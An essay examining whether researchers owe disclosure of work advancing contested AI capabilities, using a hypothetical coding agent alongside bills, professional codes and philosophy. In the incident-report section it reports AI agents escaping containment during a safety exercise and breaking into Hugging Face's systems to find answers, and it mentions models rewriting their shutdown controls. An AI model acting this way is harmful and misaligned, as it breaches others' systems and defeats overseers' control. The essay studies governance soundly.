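# Duties to disclose research that advances contested AI capabilities

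## What would a duty to announce a research trajectory require?

A duty to disclose research that advances a contested AI capability would require the people who do or fund the research to tell others where it leads. A *contested capability* is one whose development a substantial number of people want to ban, pause or make conditional on public consent. The clearest current example is superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks. Another is *automated AI research*, the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers, which many people fear is the fastest way to reach superintelligence. Much of the research that makes such capabilities easier to reach is *adjacent work*, meaning research with another, often narrower, goal. The people who do it may not think of themselves as working on the contested capability.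 Biologists faced the same difficulty over human cloning well before AI developers did.

Suppose a small team works at a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The team is improving a coding agent, a model that writes, runs and corrects software by itself, because customers want it to finish longer jobs. A change in training makes the agent better at long jobs. Then one engineer, mostly out of curiosity, gives it a question about AI training instead of a software task. The agent writes the code for an experiment, trains several small models, reads the results, drops one design and tries another. After three days, during which the engineer has to step in twice, it gives an answer she judges sound. Six months earlier, the agent would have lost track of the task within four hours. The company still plans to sell it as a coding tool in the spring.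 Does anyone have a duty to disclose what the agent did, and if so, what must they say and to whom?

### Why superintelligence and automated AI research are contested

The fear about automated AI research is largely about speed. Once AI systems can do the research that improves AI systems, each gain can speed up the next, a process called *recursive self-improvement* (RSI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggest that this process could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Speed would matter less if developers knew how to control the resulting AI. Scher and colleagues think they do not, because an automated training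 process sets the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves, and nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a chosen goal.

Scher and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops AI progress before any system can automate AI research. The coalition would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also restrict research into AI algorithms, because better algorithms would let developers get more capability from the computing they are still allowed. This restriction could affect the coding-agent team, because a better way of training models for long tasks is an algorithmic advance, whatever the team wanted it for. However, Scher and colleagues want the research limits to be as narrow as possible. They grant that their plan would forgo real benefits and give up the American lead,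 and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Support for some kind of prohibition reaches well beyond one institute. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. The statement's website has since shown 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them gathered by the campaign group Ekō. The blogger thezvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% in agreement and 5% in favour of the status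 quo. Signatures come from people who already care about the issue, and a campaign's own poll deserves some discount, but the test requires only a substantial body of opinion, and these figures are enough to meet it.

People inside the companies are uneasy too. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed a July 2026 statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Their request for the means to slow down falls well short of a ban.

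Legislators have gone further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The description of the banned systems changed within the month. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. An AI about as good as a competent person at a wide range of work would fall under the earlier wording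 but might not fall under the later one.

The bill specifically addresses automated AI research, and Casar said in the release that it would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". It would also ban what its drafters call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists examples of these, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, but noted that a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, had endorsed it.

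Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, aimed more directly at RSI. At the end of September 2026 he was planning a Human Control Over AI Act. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a ban on recursive self-improvement, and on models that rewrite their own basic goals or the controls meant to contain them and shut them down. The ban would last until the government had safeguards in place and an agency had approved the activity. In remarks carried by IANS in *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna described his target as "AI that can train itself". He said that nobody could build it yet and that governments should act before anyone could.

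The coding agent does a piece of AI development in place of a human, which might be enough to meet Casar's description. But it does not train itself, a person chose the question, and people will decide whether the answer goes into the company's next model, so it falls outside Khanna's. Much related work will also fall outside the prohibition under some definitions and arguably inside it under others. A duty to announce would be most useful at this stage, while there is still something to decide.

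Britain has a similar dispute. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a bill there too, and the Labour peer Lord Hunt has called for the UK to lead an international moratorium. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt cites British rules on in vitro fertilisation as proof that a country can regulate a powerful technology early.

President Donald Trump wants the opposite. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the same speech he announced that US documents would replace "artificial" with "super", so he may well have meant AI in general. His stated reason was the race with China, which he said the United States was winning and had to keep winning. He also trusts the companies, whose own survival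 is at stake, to police one another. House Speaker Mike Johnson prefers voluntary guardrails. In an interview cited in Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, he argued that Congress knows less about frontier AI than the people developing it. That is a fair objection to detailed rules but a weak one to disclosure, since a legislature that knows too little has more reason to want the information.

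A better argument against restriction is that delay harms people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists material abundance for everyone and medical advances that could greatly extend healthy life among the possible benefits of rapid AI progress. It lists AI takeover, and the seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, among the dangers. Anyone who gives most weight to the benefits will see a moratorium as a great loss.

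Others take positions between a ban and unrestricted development. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but declined to endorse their ban, asking for "a more measured approach". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed a speed limit on RSI. Common Dreams reported that this might include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that pace would be "too fast" and nothing in the plan would stop a dramatic acceleration.

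To call a capability contested, then, is to say that people disagree about it, without taking a side. Someone who shares Trump's optimism could still think that the engineer's company has a duty to tell people what its agent can do, and someone who wants a ban could think that disclosure is a poor substitute for one.

### The parts of the duty

"They should tell people" leaves at least five things open, and most of the disagreement about disclosure is hiding in them.

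A duty to announce a research trajectory would need to specify who owes the announcement. An engineer might have seen an AI agent work for three days, while the company's executives know whether they intend to let it help build the next model. Possibly no one at the company knows both. A duty on the engineer would reveal the result early, but it would fall on the person with the least authority to speak. A duty on the company would cover the plan, but it would depend on the executives hearing about the result. An outside funder, if there is one, could also owe some disclosure, because it paid for the work and may have seen several similar projects at once.

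The announcement could go to the public, a government, a funder or other researchers. Current American proposals mostly favour government. Sanders and Casar would have firms file plans with the new department. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Whitesides's office, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track AI self-improvement, and is the closest of these bills to an announcement duty. A filing with government may never reach the public. That does not matter if the purpose is to let officials prepare, but a confidential filing cannot secure the public buy-in that the *Statement on Superintelligence* demands, because people cannot consent to something they have not heard of.

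The duty must also specify what to disclose, which could be the work's aim, its progress, its method, or an incident along the way. For adjacent work, the aim is the wrong thing to ask for. The coding-agent team could truthfully and completely describe its aim as "build a better coding tool" and still leave out the one fact that anybody worried about RSI would want. To reach adjacent work, a duty has to cover what the work has made possible, whether or not anyone intended it.

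Notice could be due before the work starts, when a result arrives, or when a product ships. Sanders and Casar want plans disclosed before development, which suits a project that sets out to automate AI research but does little for one that gets there by accident. The coding-agent team, for example, had nothing to report on the day it began. Notice at release would come late, and some systems are never released. A company can use a model internally for months before customers see it, a practice called *internal deployment*, and it has obvious reasons to do this with a model that speeds up AI research. By the spring launch, the coding agent might have run hundreds of experiments. The team can first see where its work leads when the result arrives, but a duty tied to results also needs a test of how close a result must come to automating AI research. Three days with two interventions may or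 may not pass that test.

Finally, the duty could be moral, professional or legal. These differ in who can enforce them and what happens to someone who stays silent. A researcher who breaches a moral duty earns blame. One who breaches a professional duty might lose a conference slot or a colleague's trust, provided that the profession has a rule and somebody to apply it. A legal duty carries penalties, so its drafters have to say exactly what triggers it. The engineer could have a moral duty to speak even if no statute applies to her, and her company could comply with every statute and still have withheld something that people had a fair claim to know.

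A duty to announce a research trajectory could take forms that have very little in common. It could be a company's legal duty to tell a federal agency, in confidence and within a month, how long its agents can do AI research unaided. It could also be a researcher's moral duty to say publicly, before she begins a project, what it could lead to. Arguments for one duty do not carry over to the other, and objections may not either.

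### Trajectory, method and incident

*Trajectory disclosure* means saying where a line of research is heading and how far it has got, without saying how to reproduce it. The coding-agent team's disclosure could be very short. The company might announce that an agent built for software work can now carry out AI experiments lasting about three days with two human interventions, that the figure six months ago was under four hours, and that it expects further gains. An outside assessor could check the first two statements, but the last is a forecast that the team could make in good faith and still get wrong. A sensible duty would therefore require accuracy about how far the work has got, but only candour about where it is heading.

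*Method disclosure* means publishing the details others would need to reproduce a result. For this team, those are the training procedure, the data, the code and perhaps the model itself. The same material can also be given privately to a single recipient. For example, a bill summarised by LegisTrack, an unofficial legislation tracker, would require developers of advanced AI to give the US Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request.

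An *incident report* covers something that went wrong. The standard recent example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before Congress, would require incident reports so that people can learn from failures, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

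The engineer's three days produced no incident. The agent stayed where it should and gave a good answer, so even a company that reported every failure promptly and in full would have nothing to report. Incident reporting is valuable, but it cannot replace trajectory disclosure, because people who worry about RSI need to hear about successes, and the better an agent works, the less there is to report as an incident. Suppose instead that the agent, during an ordinary software job, uses a password it found in a file and deletes a customer's database. The company owes the customer an account of what happened, and perhaps owes a regulator one too. It need not explain how it trained the agent, and the account would have no bearing on whether the agent can do AI research.

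A team can publish its method without revealing its research trajectory. Suppose the team writes a paper on its new training procedure for a conference that requires full code, and tests the agent only on software tasks. Any well-equipped laboratory could then rebuild the agent, including its skill at AI experiments, but a reader of the paper would learn only about a better coding tool. The paper would contain no false statements, yet it would tell the public almost nothing it might want to know.

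The company could also do the reverse and publish its short announcement about three-day experiments while keeping the training procedure secret. Officials and voters would learn that automated AI research had come closer. Rivals would learn that such experiments are possible, but they would not get the procedure. Objections to publishing the procedure, whether based on trade secrecy or safety, therefore do not by themselves justify withholding the announcement.

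## Why might researchers owe the public an announcement?

Since the 1940s, the standard view has been that scientists need not consider the social effects of their work, and so owe the public no announcement. The philosopher Heather Douglas describes and attacks this view in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003). Percy Bridgman, a physicist and Nobel laureate, stated it forcefully in 1947, calling artificial limits on the tools or subject matter of science unthinkable. In *On Genies and Bottles* (2009), Koepsell uses the term "scientific firewall" for the similar idea that science is morally neutral and only the engineers and politicians who apply it can be to blame.

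Douglas replies by asking when a job excuses people from ordinary duties. A defence lawyer who learns of a client's past crime may keep quiet where others would have to report it, because the justice system gives somebody else the task of uncovering crime. In science, nobody else has the corresponding task. The value of knowledge does not excuse scientists either, since we would not hand over our children for chemical testing however much it taught us. Scientists therefore keep the ordinary duties not to be reckless (knowingly creating an unreasonable risk) or negligent (failing to notice a risk they should have noticed). Someone who burns the brush off a dry field in summer is to blame if the fire spreads, whether he ignored the risk or never thought about it.

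Douglas wants scientists to weigh the risks of their work, and Koepsell wants them sometimes to refuse it. Their arguments establish a duty to think about consequences, but not a duty to tell anyone about them. Four further arguments might extend this to a duty to make a public announcement.

### Special knowledge

1. Some researchers can foresee a serious risk that nobody outside their work can see yet.
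2. Anyone who alone foresees a serious risk to others, and can warn them at a reasonable cost, should warn them.
3. Therefore these researchers should give a warning.

*The Idea of Precaution*, which sets out ethical requirements for regulating new biotechnologies, makes nearly this argument. Researchers and their institutions are often the first or only ones able to recognise the damage their work could do, so they must alert "the authorities and the public at an early stage". The state in turn must receive the information and react quickly.

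Douglas's best example of special knowledge comes from the atomic bomb. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, physicists worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. One of them, Hans Bethe, worked through the physics and found that this was impossible. Douglas asks who else could have foreseen the danger and ruled it out. Probably nobody could have, but Bethe did this inside a secret project without telling the public. He could settle the question himself, whereas the coding-agent team cannot, because the effect of its three-day result depends on what its own executives decide, how far other companies have got and how governments respond. When researchers notice a risk they cannot resolve alone, their duty to think about it gives them a reason to tell someone.

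The team's special knowledge is also narrower than it may seem, and it is temporary. Anyone can see that coding agents are improving, because companies sell them, but outsiders do not know that this agent went from four hours to three days on AI research. Within months, a rival may find something similar or customers may discover the improvement themselves, so the argument is strongest soon after the result arrives. It also depends on the downsides of a warning being reasonable, so it fails if the announcement itself does serious harm.

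### Consent

1. People should have a say over a technology that could put all of them at grave risk and would be hard to undo.
2. They can have that say only if they hear about the technology while they could still refuse it or set conditions.
3. With adjacent work, the researchers are often the only people who can tell them in time.
4. Therefore the researchers should tell them.

Modern research ethics grew out of abuses such as the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and it gives experimental subjects a right to informed consent. The Belmont Report, a founding American statement of the field, rests on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Koepsell argues that these principles should also protect humanity as a whole when research could harm humanity as a whole, because everyone is then its subject. He does not conclude that everyone should get the information that a subject gets, though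 that would be the natural next step. Instead, he wants better moral education for scientists, so that they would sometimes decline to investigate or publish something. This would protect people without asking them.

His account of smallpox shows why timing matters so much to this argument. The disease had disappeared from nature by 1977, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept frozen stocks of the virus, ostensibly for research. Soviet scientists then made weapons from it, and samples apparently left at least one of the two official stores. Some Americans later defended further smallpox research because terrorists might use the virus, a danger that existed only because governments had kept it. Once something has been done, its results can become reasons to continue. A company that had already automated its AI research could likewise say, perhaps truthfully, that rivals would soon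 do the same and that it was too late to stop.

The comparison with medicine is limited because a patient can refuse to join a trial without stopping others from joining, but nobody can refuse superintelligence for herself alone. Consent here has to mean a collective decision, made through elections and legislatures, in which some people will lose. Nobody asks the public to approve most inventions, so the argument is plausible only for risks that are both grave and hard to undo. Someone who expects enormous benefits could also object that the sick people a moratorium would harm have not consented to the delay. That is a good reason to give optimists a vote too, and they also need to know what they are voting on.

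### Contribution

1. Someone who helps to create a risk for others owes them more than a bystander does.
2. Researchers who bring a contested capability nearer help to create its risks, whatever they were aiming at.
3. A warning is among the least that they owe.
4. Therefore these researchers should give one.

If the duty to tell the public came from special knowledge, it would apply even to an outside auditor who happened to see the coding agent's results, whereas a duty based on contribution applies only to the people who built the agent and the company that paid them. *Taking action on developmental toxicity*, a paper on chemicals that harm children's development, draws the same distinction: scientists share with other citizens the duties that come from helping to cause the harm, and have further duties because they are better able to stop it.

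Researchers contribute to what follows from their work even when their intentions are good. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, argues that focusing on researchers' intentions overlooks the harms that arise when other people repurpose their results. According to *The Responsible Scientist* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, John Forge argues in his book on the subject that scientists are responsible for outcomes they foresaw or could have foreseen, as well as those they intended.

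Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, imagines a biologist who publishes basic research on cells, including a detailed description of how it might be used to make a bacterium more dangerous. Months later, somebody uses the description in an attack. Ehni says the biologist may have done something like leaving a pile of stones where people were looking for some, though he did not throw one through a window or pay anyone else to. If he should have known about those people, he was negligent, but only slightly. Ehni thinks that even slight responsibility for a fatal outcome can support strict duties, and he considers four: stopping the research, systematically looking for dangerous uses, informing public authorities, and keeping results secret. He concludes that all four are *imperfect duties* in Kant's sense. Like the duty to help others, they are real, but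 what they require in a given case depends on judgement.

The work of Ehni's biologist causes harm only if a criminal misuses it. The coding-agent team is more directly connected to the outcome, because its own employer may use the agent for AI research next month. But many teams are improving coding agents, so if this one stopped, automated AI research might arrive only slightly later.

Koepsell calls the careless form of "someone else will do it anyway" the "eventual" fallacy, but he does not reject the thought altogether. He proposes that a scientist may investigate something very dangerous only if L + P > R, where L is the likelihood that others will discover and use it independently, P is the potential benefit of investigating now, and R is the risk. For smallpox research he suggests an L of 70, a P of 10 and an R of 90, so the research fails the test. Koepsell calls the calculus crude.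 He made up the numbers, and there is no obvious way to add a likelihood to a benefit. But he is right that the decision depends partly on L, and a team can estimate L only if it knows how far other teams have got. Without trajectory disclosure, each company has to guess, and each has a commercial reason to assume that its rivals are close behind.

### Candour

1. People who describe their work to others should not knowingly leave them with a false belief about something that matters to them.
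2. A description that mentions only the narrow aim can leave people believing that the work has no bearing on a contested capability.
3. Therefore researchers who describe such work should also say what else it has made possible.

This argument applies only to people who have chosen to speak. If the coding-agent team says nothing about its work, it misleads nobody. Once it speaks, whether it misleads depends largely on what the listener reasonably expects. A customer reading a product page wants to know whether the tool can repair software, and does not expect a full account of the company's research. But if a legislator asks whether the company is working towards automated AI research, and the company answers that it makes coding tools, the answer may be true but will still mislead her.

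Candour also requires researchers not to exaggerate. The IEEE, a professional association for engineers, asks its members to be "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates". The coding-agent team could not honestly announce that it had automated AI research after only one successful piece of research, even if the announcement might please investors.

### How likely must the harm be?

These arguments would go too far if they made every researcher responsible for whatever might follow from a discovery. The bioethicist Frida Kuhlau tried to define the limits of responsibility for *dual-use research*, legitimate work that others could turn to harmful ends such as biological weapons. In the first study of her thesis, *Responsible Conduct in Dual Use Research*, she and her colleagues judge proposed duties by whether they concern harm that scientists can be expected to prevent. The harm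 should be foreseeable and highly probable. They reject a general duty to prevent bioterrorism because it goes beyond what life scientists are responsible for. But they think it reasonable, under certain conditions, to ask scientists to consider the possible negative implications of their research, protect sensitive material and report activities of concern.

The engineer who ran the three-day experiment has no duty to prevent superintelligence, because she could no more do that than a biologist could prevent bioterrorism. A duty to consider what the result means and report it would be much more modest. Her company will very likely use the agent for more AI research, and she can foresee this. Some experts fear catastrophe and others think it remote, but hardly anyone could show that it is highly probable. The duty to report therefore fails the probability test if the harm in question is catastrophe.

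The test also assumes that people agree on what counts as harm. Nearly everyone thinks a biological attack is harmful, but automated AI research is contested partly because many people expect it to do good. A duty to announce such research therefore needs a different condition, such as a high probability that the work will bring the contested capability closer. The coding agent could meet that condition without the engineer deciding whether superintelligence would be a disaster.

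Kuhlau and colleagues later proposed a principle with a lower threshold, which *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes. It requires the scientific community to take precautions where there is "serious and credible concern" that legitimate life-science research threatens human health or security. This principle would fit the coding agent more easily, and it places the obligation on the community instead of on one engineer. The philosopher Steve Clarke asks what such a principle adds to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would already count plausible, serious risks. It may add little for disclosure, because a short announcement is usually less burdensome than stopping the work, so a smaller danger can justify it.

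### What the professional codes require

Many AI researchers belong to a profession whose codes of conduct require members to disclose certain dangers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code obliges members to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". If those in charge do not deal with the danger, members may have to "blow the whistle". The IEEE code commits members to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment".

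Both clauses include the word "might", so they cover harm that has not happened yet. But the ACM clause concerns signs of risk in a system, and the IEEE clause concerns factors that a member could disclose promptly, which suggests that the source of the harm must already exist and be detectable. Both would cover a coding agent that leaked passwords, but they would cover one that safely completes an AI experiment only if its usefulness for AI research counts as a danger in itself, which is the point in dispute.

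Other clauses come closer to covering a trajectory. *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* reports that members should give "full disclosure of all pertinent system capabilities, limitations, and potential problems". The word "capabilities" extends this duty to what a system does well. However, the disclosure goes only to "the appropriate parties", which a company could reasonably read as its managers and customers. The IEEE also wants members to improve society's understanding of the "capabilities and societal implications" of emerging technologies. This is the broadest language in either code, and it concerns the future, but a member could honour it by giving public lectures on AI without ever mentioning her employer's unreleased agent.

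Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* quotes an ACM rule that systems whose future risks nobody can reliably predict require "frequent reassessment of risk". The rule fits a fast-improving agent well, and the code also requires members to report any issue that might result in major risk. But the report again goes only to the appropriate parties, and a successful AI experiment counts as such an issue only for someone who already thinks automated AI research is dangerous.

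Biologists have gone further in asking their colleagues to look ahead. The science academies of more than 60 countries endorsed a 2005 statement on biosecurity, under which scientists should always consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their activities. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reprints its principles. A scientist could still consider a consequence without disclosing it. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reviewed eight codes on the misuse of biology and found that their proposed rules include one to "report and document risks". Applied to AI, that rule would come nearer to a duty on the coding-agent team, though it again concerns risks of misuse.

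The computing codes clearly require members to report a present danger, and may require them to disclose a new capability to someone. Only a generous reading would oblige them to tell the public where their research is heading.

### Objections

Researchers may be bad at predicting where their work will lead. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes this difficulty in biology, where many of those involved cannot assess malign uses. A reviewer has to imagine what unspecified people might build from a finding, how destructive it would be, and how likely it is over an undefined period. If researchers announced every such guess, most of the warnings might be wrong, and the public would learn to ignore them. People could also come to treat the lack of a warning as proof of safety, when it meant only that nobody in the laboratory had thought of the danger.

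This objection is much stronger against a duty to predict than against a duty to report progress. The coding-agent team can report that its agent now works for three days on AI research without forecasting RSI. If the team forecasts badly, it has a reason to give the measurement to people who might forecast better. Its position is also easier than the biologist's, because the company that built the agent is the one most likely to use it for AI research. Douglas adds that scientists routinely discuss the implications of their work with one another, so it is often possible to establish what a reasonable member of the field should have foreseen. But the objection largely succeeds for a team that has an idea and no results, because that team can offer only a forecast.

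Others will say that ordinary publication is enough. Sharing important results is already part of a scientist's job, and open papers expose claims to people competent to criticise them. In one case, publication seems to have worked as a warning without the need for a separate announcement. Australian researchers who inserted a mouse gene into the mousepox virus found that it could now kill vaccinated mice. By Koepsell's account, they reported this in a conference poster and a journal article, and American military researchers saw at once what the finding could mean for smallpox.

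The mousepox paper warned specialists, but it was a poor warning because it also gave them the method. Ordinary publication doesn't help when researchers don't publish. Douglas noted in 2003 that business interests were already keeping more research secret, and the coding-agent team may never write a paper. AI researchers also seem to think that ordinary publication is not always enough. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, though only 17% of those contacted took part. They reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). About 84% of respondents thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but 59% also wanted work with some chance of adverse impact to be reviewed before publication, although such a review is not a public announcement.

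A deeper worry is that a duty to declare harmful uses could threaten academic freedom. Almost any research has some remote harmful use, so scientists could be forced to supply evidence against their own projects. A politician who disliked a field could then quote the declarations when its funding came up for renewal, and cautious researchers would choose safer subjects. Several academics interviewed for *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* resisted even thinking about safety so early. One said that a researcher should not be held back "because of potential safety issues way down the line". Koepsell, a critic of the scientific firewall, grants that government regulation of inquiry is "tricky at best, Orwellian at worst".

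An announcement duty takes away researchers' freedom to stay silent about certain results, but they can still choose their subjects and methods and say that critics are wrong about the dangers. Ehni reports the philosopher Hans Jonas's argument that scientists could claim to be free of all restrictions while their work was pure contemplation, but that most modern science is bound up with technology and so belongs to the world of action. A company building a commercial coding agent is plainly acting in the world and can hardly claim academic freedom. The objection is much stronger for a university mathematician whose theorem might help AI training in ten years. A duty that covered her would cover nearly everybody, and the worry about politicians would then be justified.

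The last objection is that governments, not researchers, should weigh the social effects of a technology. The coding-agent team is unelected, and its skill at training models gives it no special insight into what society should want. *Ten simple rules for socially responsible science* acknowledges a practical version of this objection, that individual scientists are already overburdened and that institutions and regulation may be better placed to make research socially responsible. Politi makes the related argument in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science* (2024) that scientists can reconcile their duties to produce knowledge and to serve society more easily as a group than individually.

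Douglas replies that governments could take over all the weighing only by following the research at every decision point, with the power to change what the scientists do. That would destroy the autonomy that the objection is often meant to protect. A researcher who leaves the weighing to government also needs to make sure that officials have the information to do it. They cannot judge the coding agent's result until the team tells them about it, so the objection supports a duty to disclose, although only to an authority.

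### Telling the public or telling an authority

Researchers with special knowledge of a risk have a duty to warn whoever can act on it. For most technical risks, that is an authority with the staff to check the claim and the power to respond. *Startup Ethics* argues that scientists and engineers should also try to alert the people at risk. This makes sense when those people can protect themselves, as patients can by refusing an unreliable blood test. But a member of the public who hears about the coding agent can do almost nothing to protect herself except take part in politics, and the reason to give her that chance comes from the argument from consent.

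Basing the duty on contribution to the risk gives a similar result. The team owes something to everyone its work puts at risk, but it can meet much of that duty by helping to reduce the risk, and a competent regulator may be able to do more with the information than the public could. Ehni's list accordingly includes informing public authorities. He would prefer a mixed body of scientists and officials, because public authorities alone lack the scientific competence and scientists alone lack knowledge of security threats. Researchers might also trust such a body more readily. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations were among the most trusted to shape AI in the public interest, while national governments scored relatively low.

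Consent requires telling the public, because an official cannot consent for people who do not know there is a question. Citizens let representatives decide many things for them, including some secret ones, but they can hold those representatives to account only if they know roughly what is being decided. For a contested capability, they need to know how close researchers are to achieving it. Candour can also require a public statement, but only from those who have already described their work in public. If the company has told only a regulator about its coding tool, it only has to correct the regulator's impression.

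The case for a duty to the public therefore depends mainly on the argument from consent. Someone might reject that argument because they think elected governments can decide such matters well enough on confidential advice. They could still accept the arguments from special knowledge and contribution, but conclude that the company should quietly inform an agency. This conclusion assumes that some agency is responsible for receiving the information and able to understand it. If no such agency exists, or if it has been warned and done nothing, even the argument from special knowledge becomes a reason to tell the public.

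## How close must the work be to the contested capability?

Almost all computing research helps AI a little. Better chips make training cheaper, and a theorem about optimisation may improve a training method ten years from now. A duty to announce all of this would produce so many announcements that nobody would read them. The duty needs a limit that exempts most computer scientists but still covers the coding-agent team.

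Three pieces of work might each bring automated AI research closer. Some programmers write a faster *kernel*, a small program that carries out a common calculation on an AI chip. A university group publishes a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks, to measure how well AI agents do research. The coding-agent team has built an agent that can run AI experiments for three days but has not published the result. Most people would probably want an announcement only from the coding-agent team, but it is harder to say which rule gives that answer.

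### Five possible tests

One possible test is foreseeability, meaning whether a competent person in the field could expect the work to bring the capability closer. As with negligence, it depends on what researchers should have expected. But foreseeability alone excludes very little. The programmers who wrote the kernel know almost for certain that AI developers will use it, though they can also foresee that it will make hardly any difference.

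That suggests judging the work by how much closer it brings the capability. This test deals with the kernel easily, but nobody can measure the size of a contribution very well, and many small contributions may add up to a large one.

Exempting work that has other substantial uses would defeat the duty to disclose, because adjacent work by definition has another goal. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) point out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that much AI research develops very general capabilities, which makes its risks so hard to assess in advance. An exemption seems fair to people who make a useful tool that somebody else puts to a troubling purpose. But although other uses are a good reason not to forbid the work, they don't make the news about automated AI research any less important. The team can mention the benefits in its announcement.

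Another excuse for not disclosing is that others would soon do the same thing anyway. Whittlestone and Ovadya discuss this as a reason to doubt that researchers achieve much by withholding dangerous results, since another group may well develop and release them. They answer that a delay can still give people time to build defences, as it often does in computer security. For a duty to announce, the likelihood that others will soon follow is mostly a reason to disclose. If three rivals are a month away from the coding agent's result, automated AI research is closer than it would be if one team had been lucky, and the public has more reason to hear about it. The duty would be weaker if a rival were about to *announce* the same result, but companies that keep such results secret cannot expect this of one another.

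The last exemption is for work that outsiders already know about. It is the best of the exemptions, because a team cannot disclose what everybody has heard. It covers the benchmark, which anyone can download, and it would cover the kernel if the programmers published it. It would not cover the coding agent. But a legislator may not know what every specialist knows, and specialists may know about thirty separate advances without anyone having worked out their combined effect.

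The duty should therefore cover work that makes a foreseeable and large enough contribution to the contested capability, unless the information to be disclosed is already public. It should still apply when the work has other uses or rivals are likely to catch up.

### "Reasonably anticipated" in the American biology rules

American officials have been trying to draw a similar line in biology since 2012. Their rules covered *dual-use research of concern*, the dual-use work in the life sciences that someone could most easily turn to serious harm. The 2012 definition covered research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide something that could be "directly misapplied" to pose a significant threat, as quoted in the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight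 of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) kept "reasonably anticipated" but replaced "directly" with "with no, or only minor, modification".

Under the 2024 policy's definition, researchers can reasonably anticipate an outcome if people with the relevant expertise would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". These experts need not be confident that it will happen, though an outcome they consider technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

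This wording combines two conditions. The likelihood condition is a version of foreseeability, judged by what experts would expect. The modification condition concerns distance, or how much someone would still have to do before the result became dangerous. Distance is useful for AI because it is easier to judge than how many months of acceleration a result would cause. A faster kernel by itself is very far from automating AI research, while the coding agent has already done three days of that research.

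The 2024 policy combined judgement with fixed criteria. In its broader category of research, a project was assessed for concern only if it involved a listed pathogen or toxin and one of nine listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Most biologists could rule themselves out by checking the list of pathogens. AI has no equivalent of that list, but a regulator could write a list of outcomes, which might include "an agent completes AI experiments lasting more than a day".

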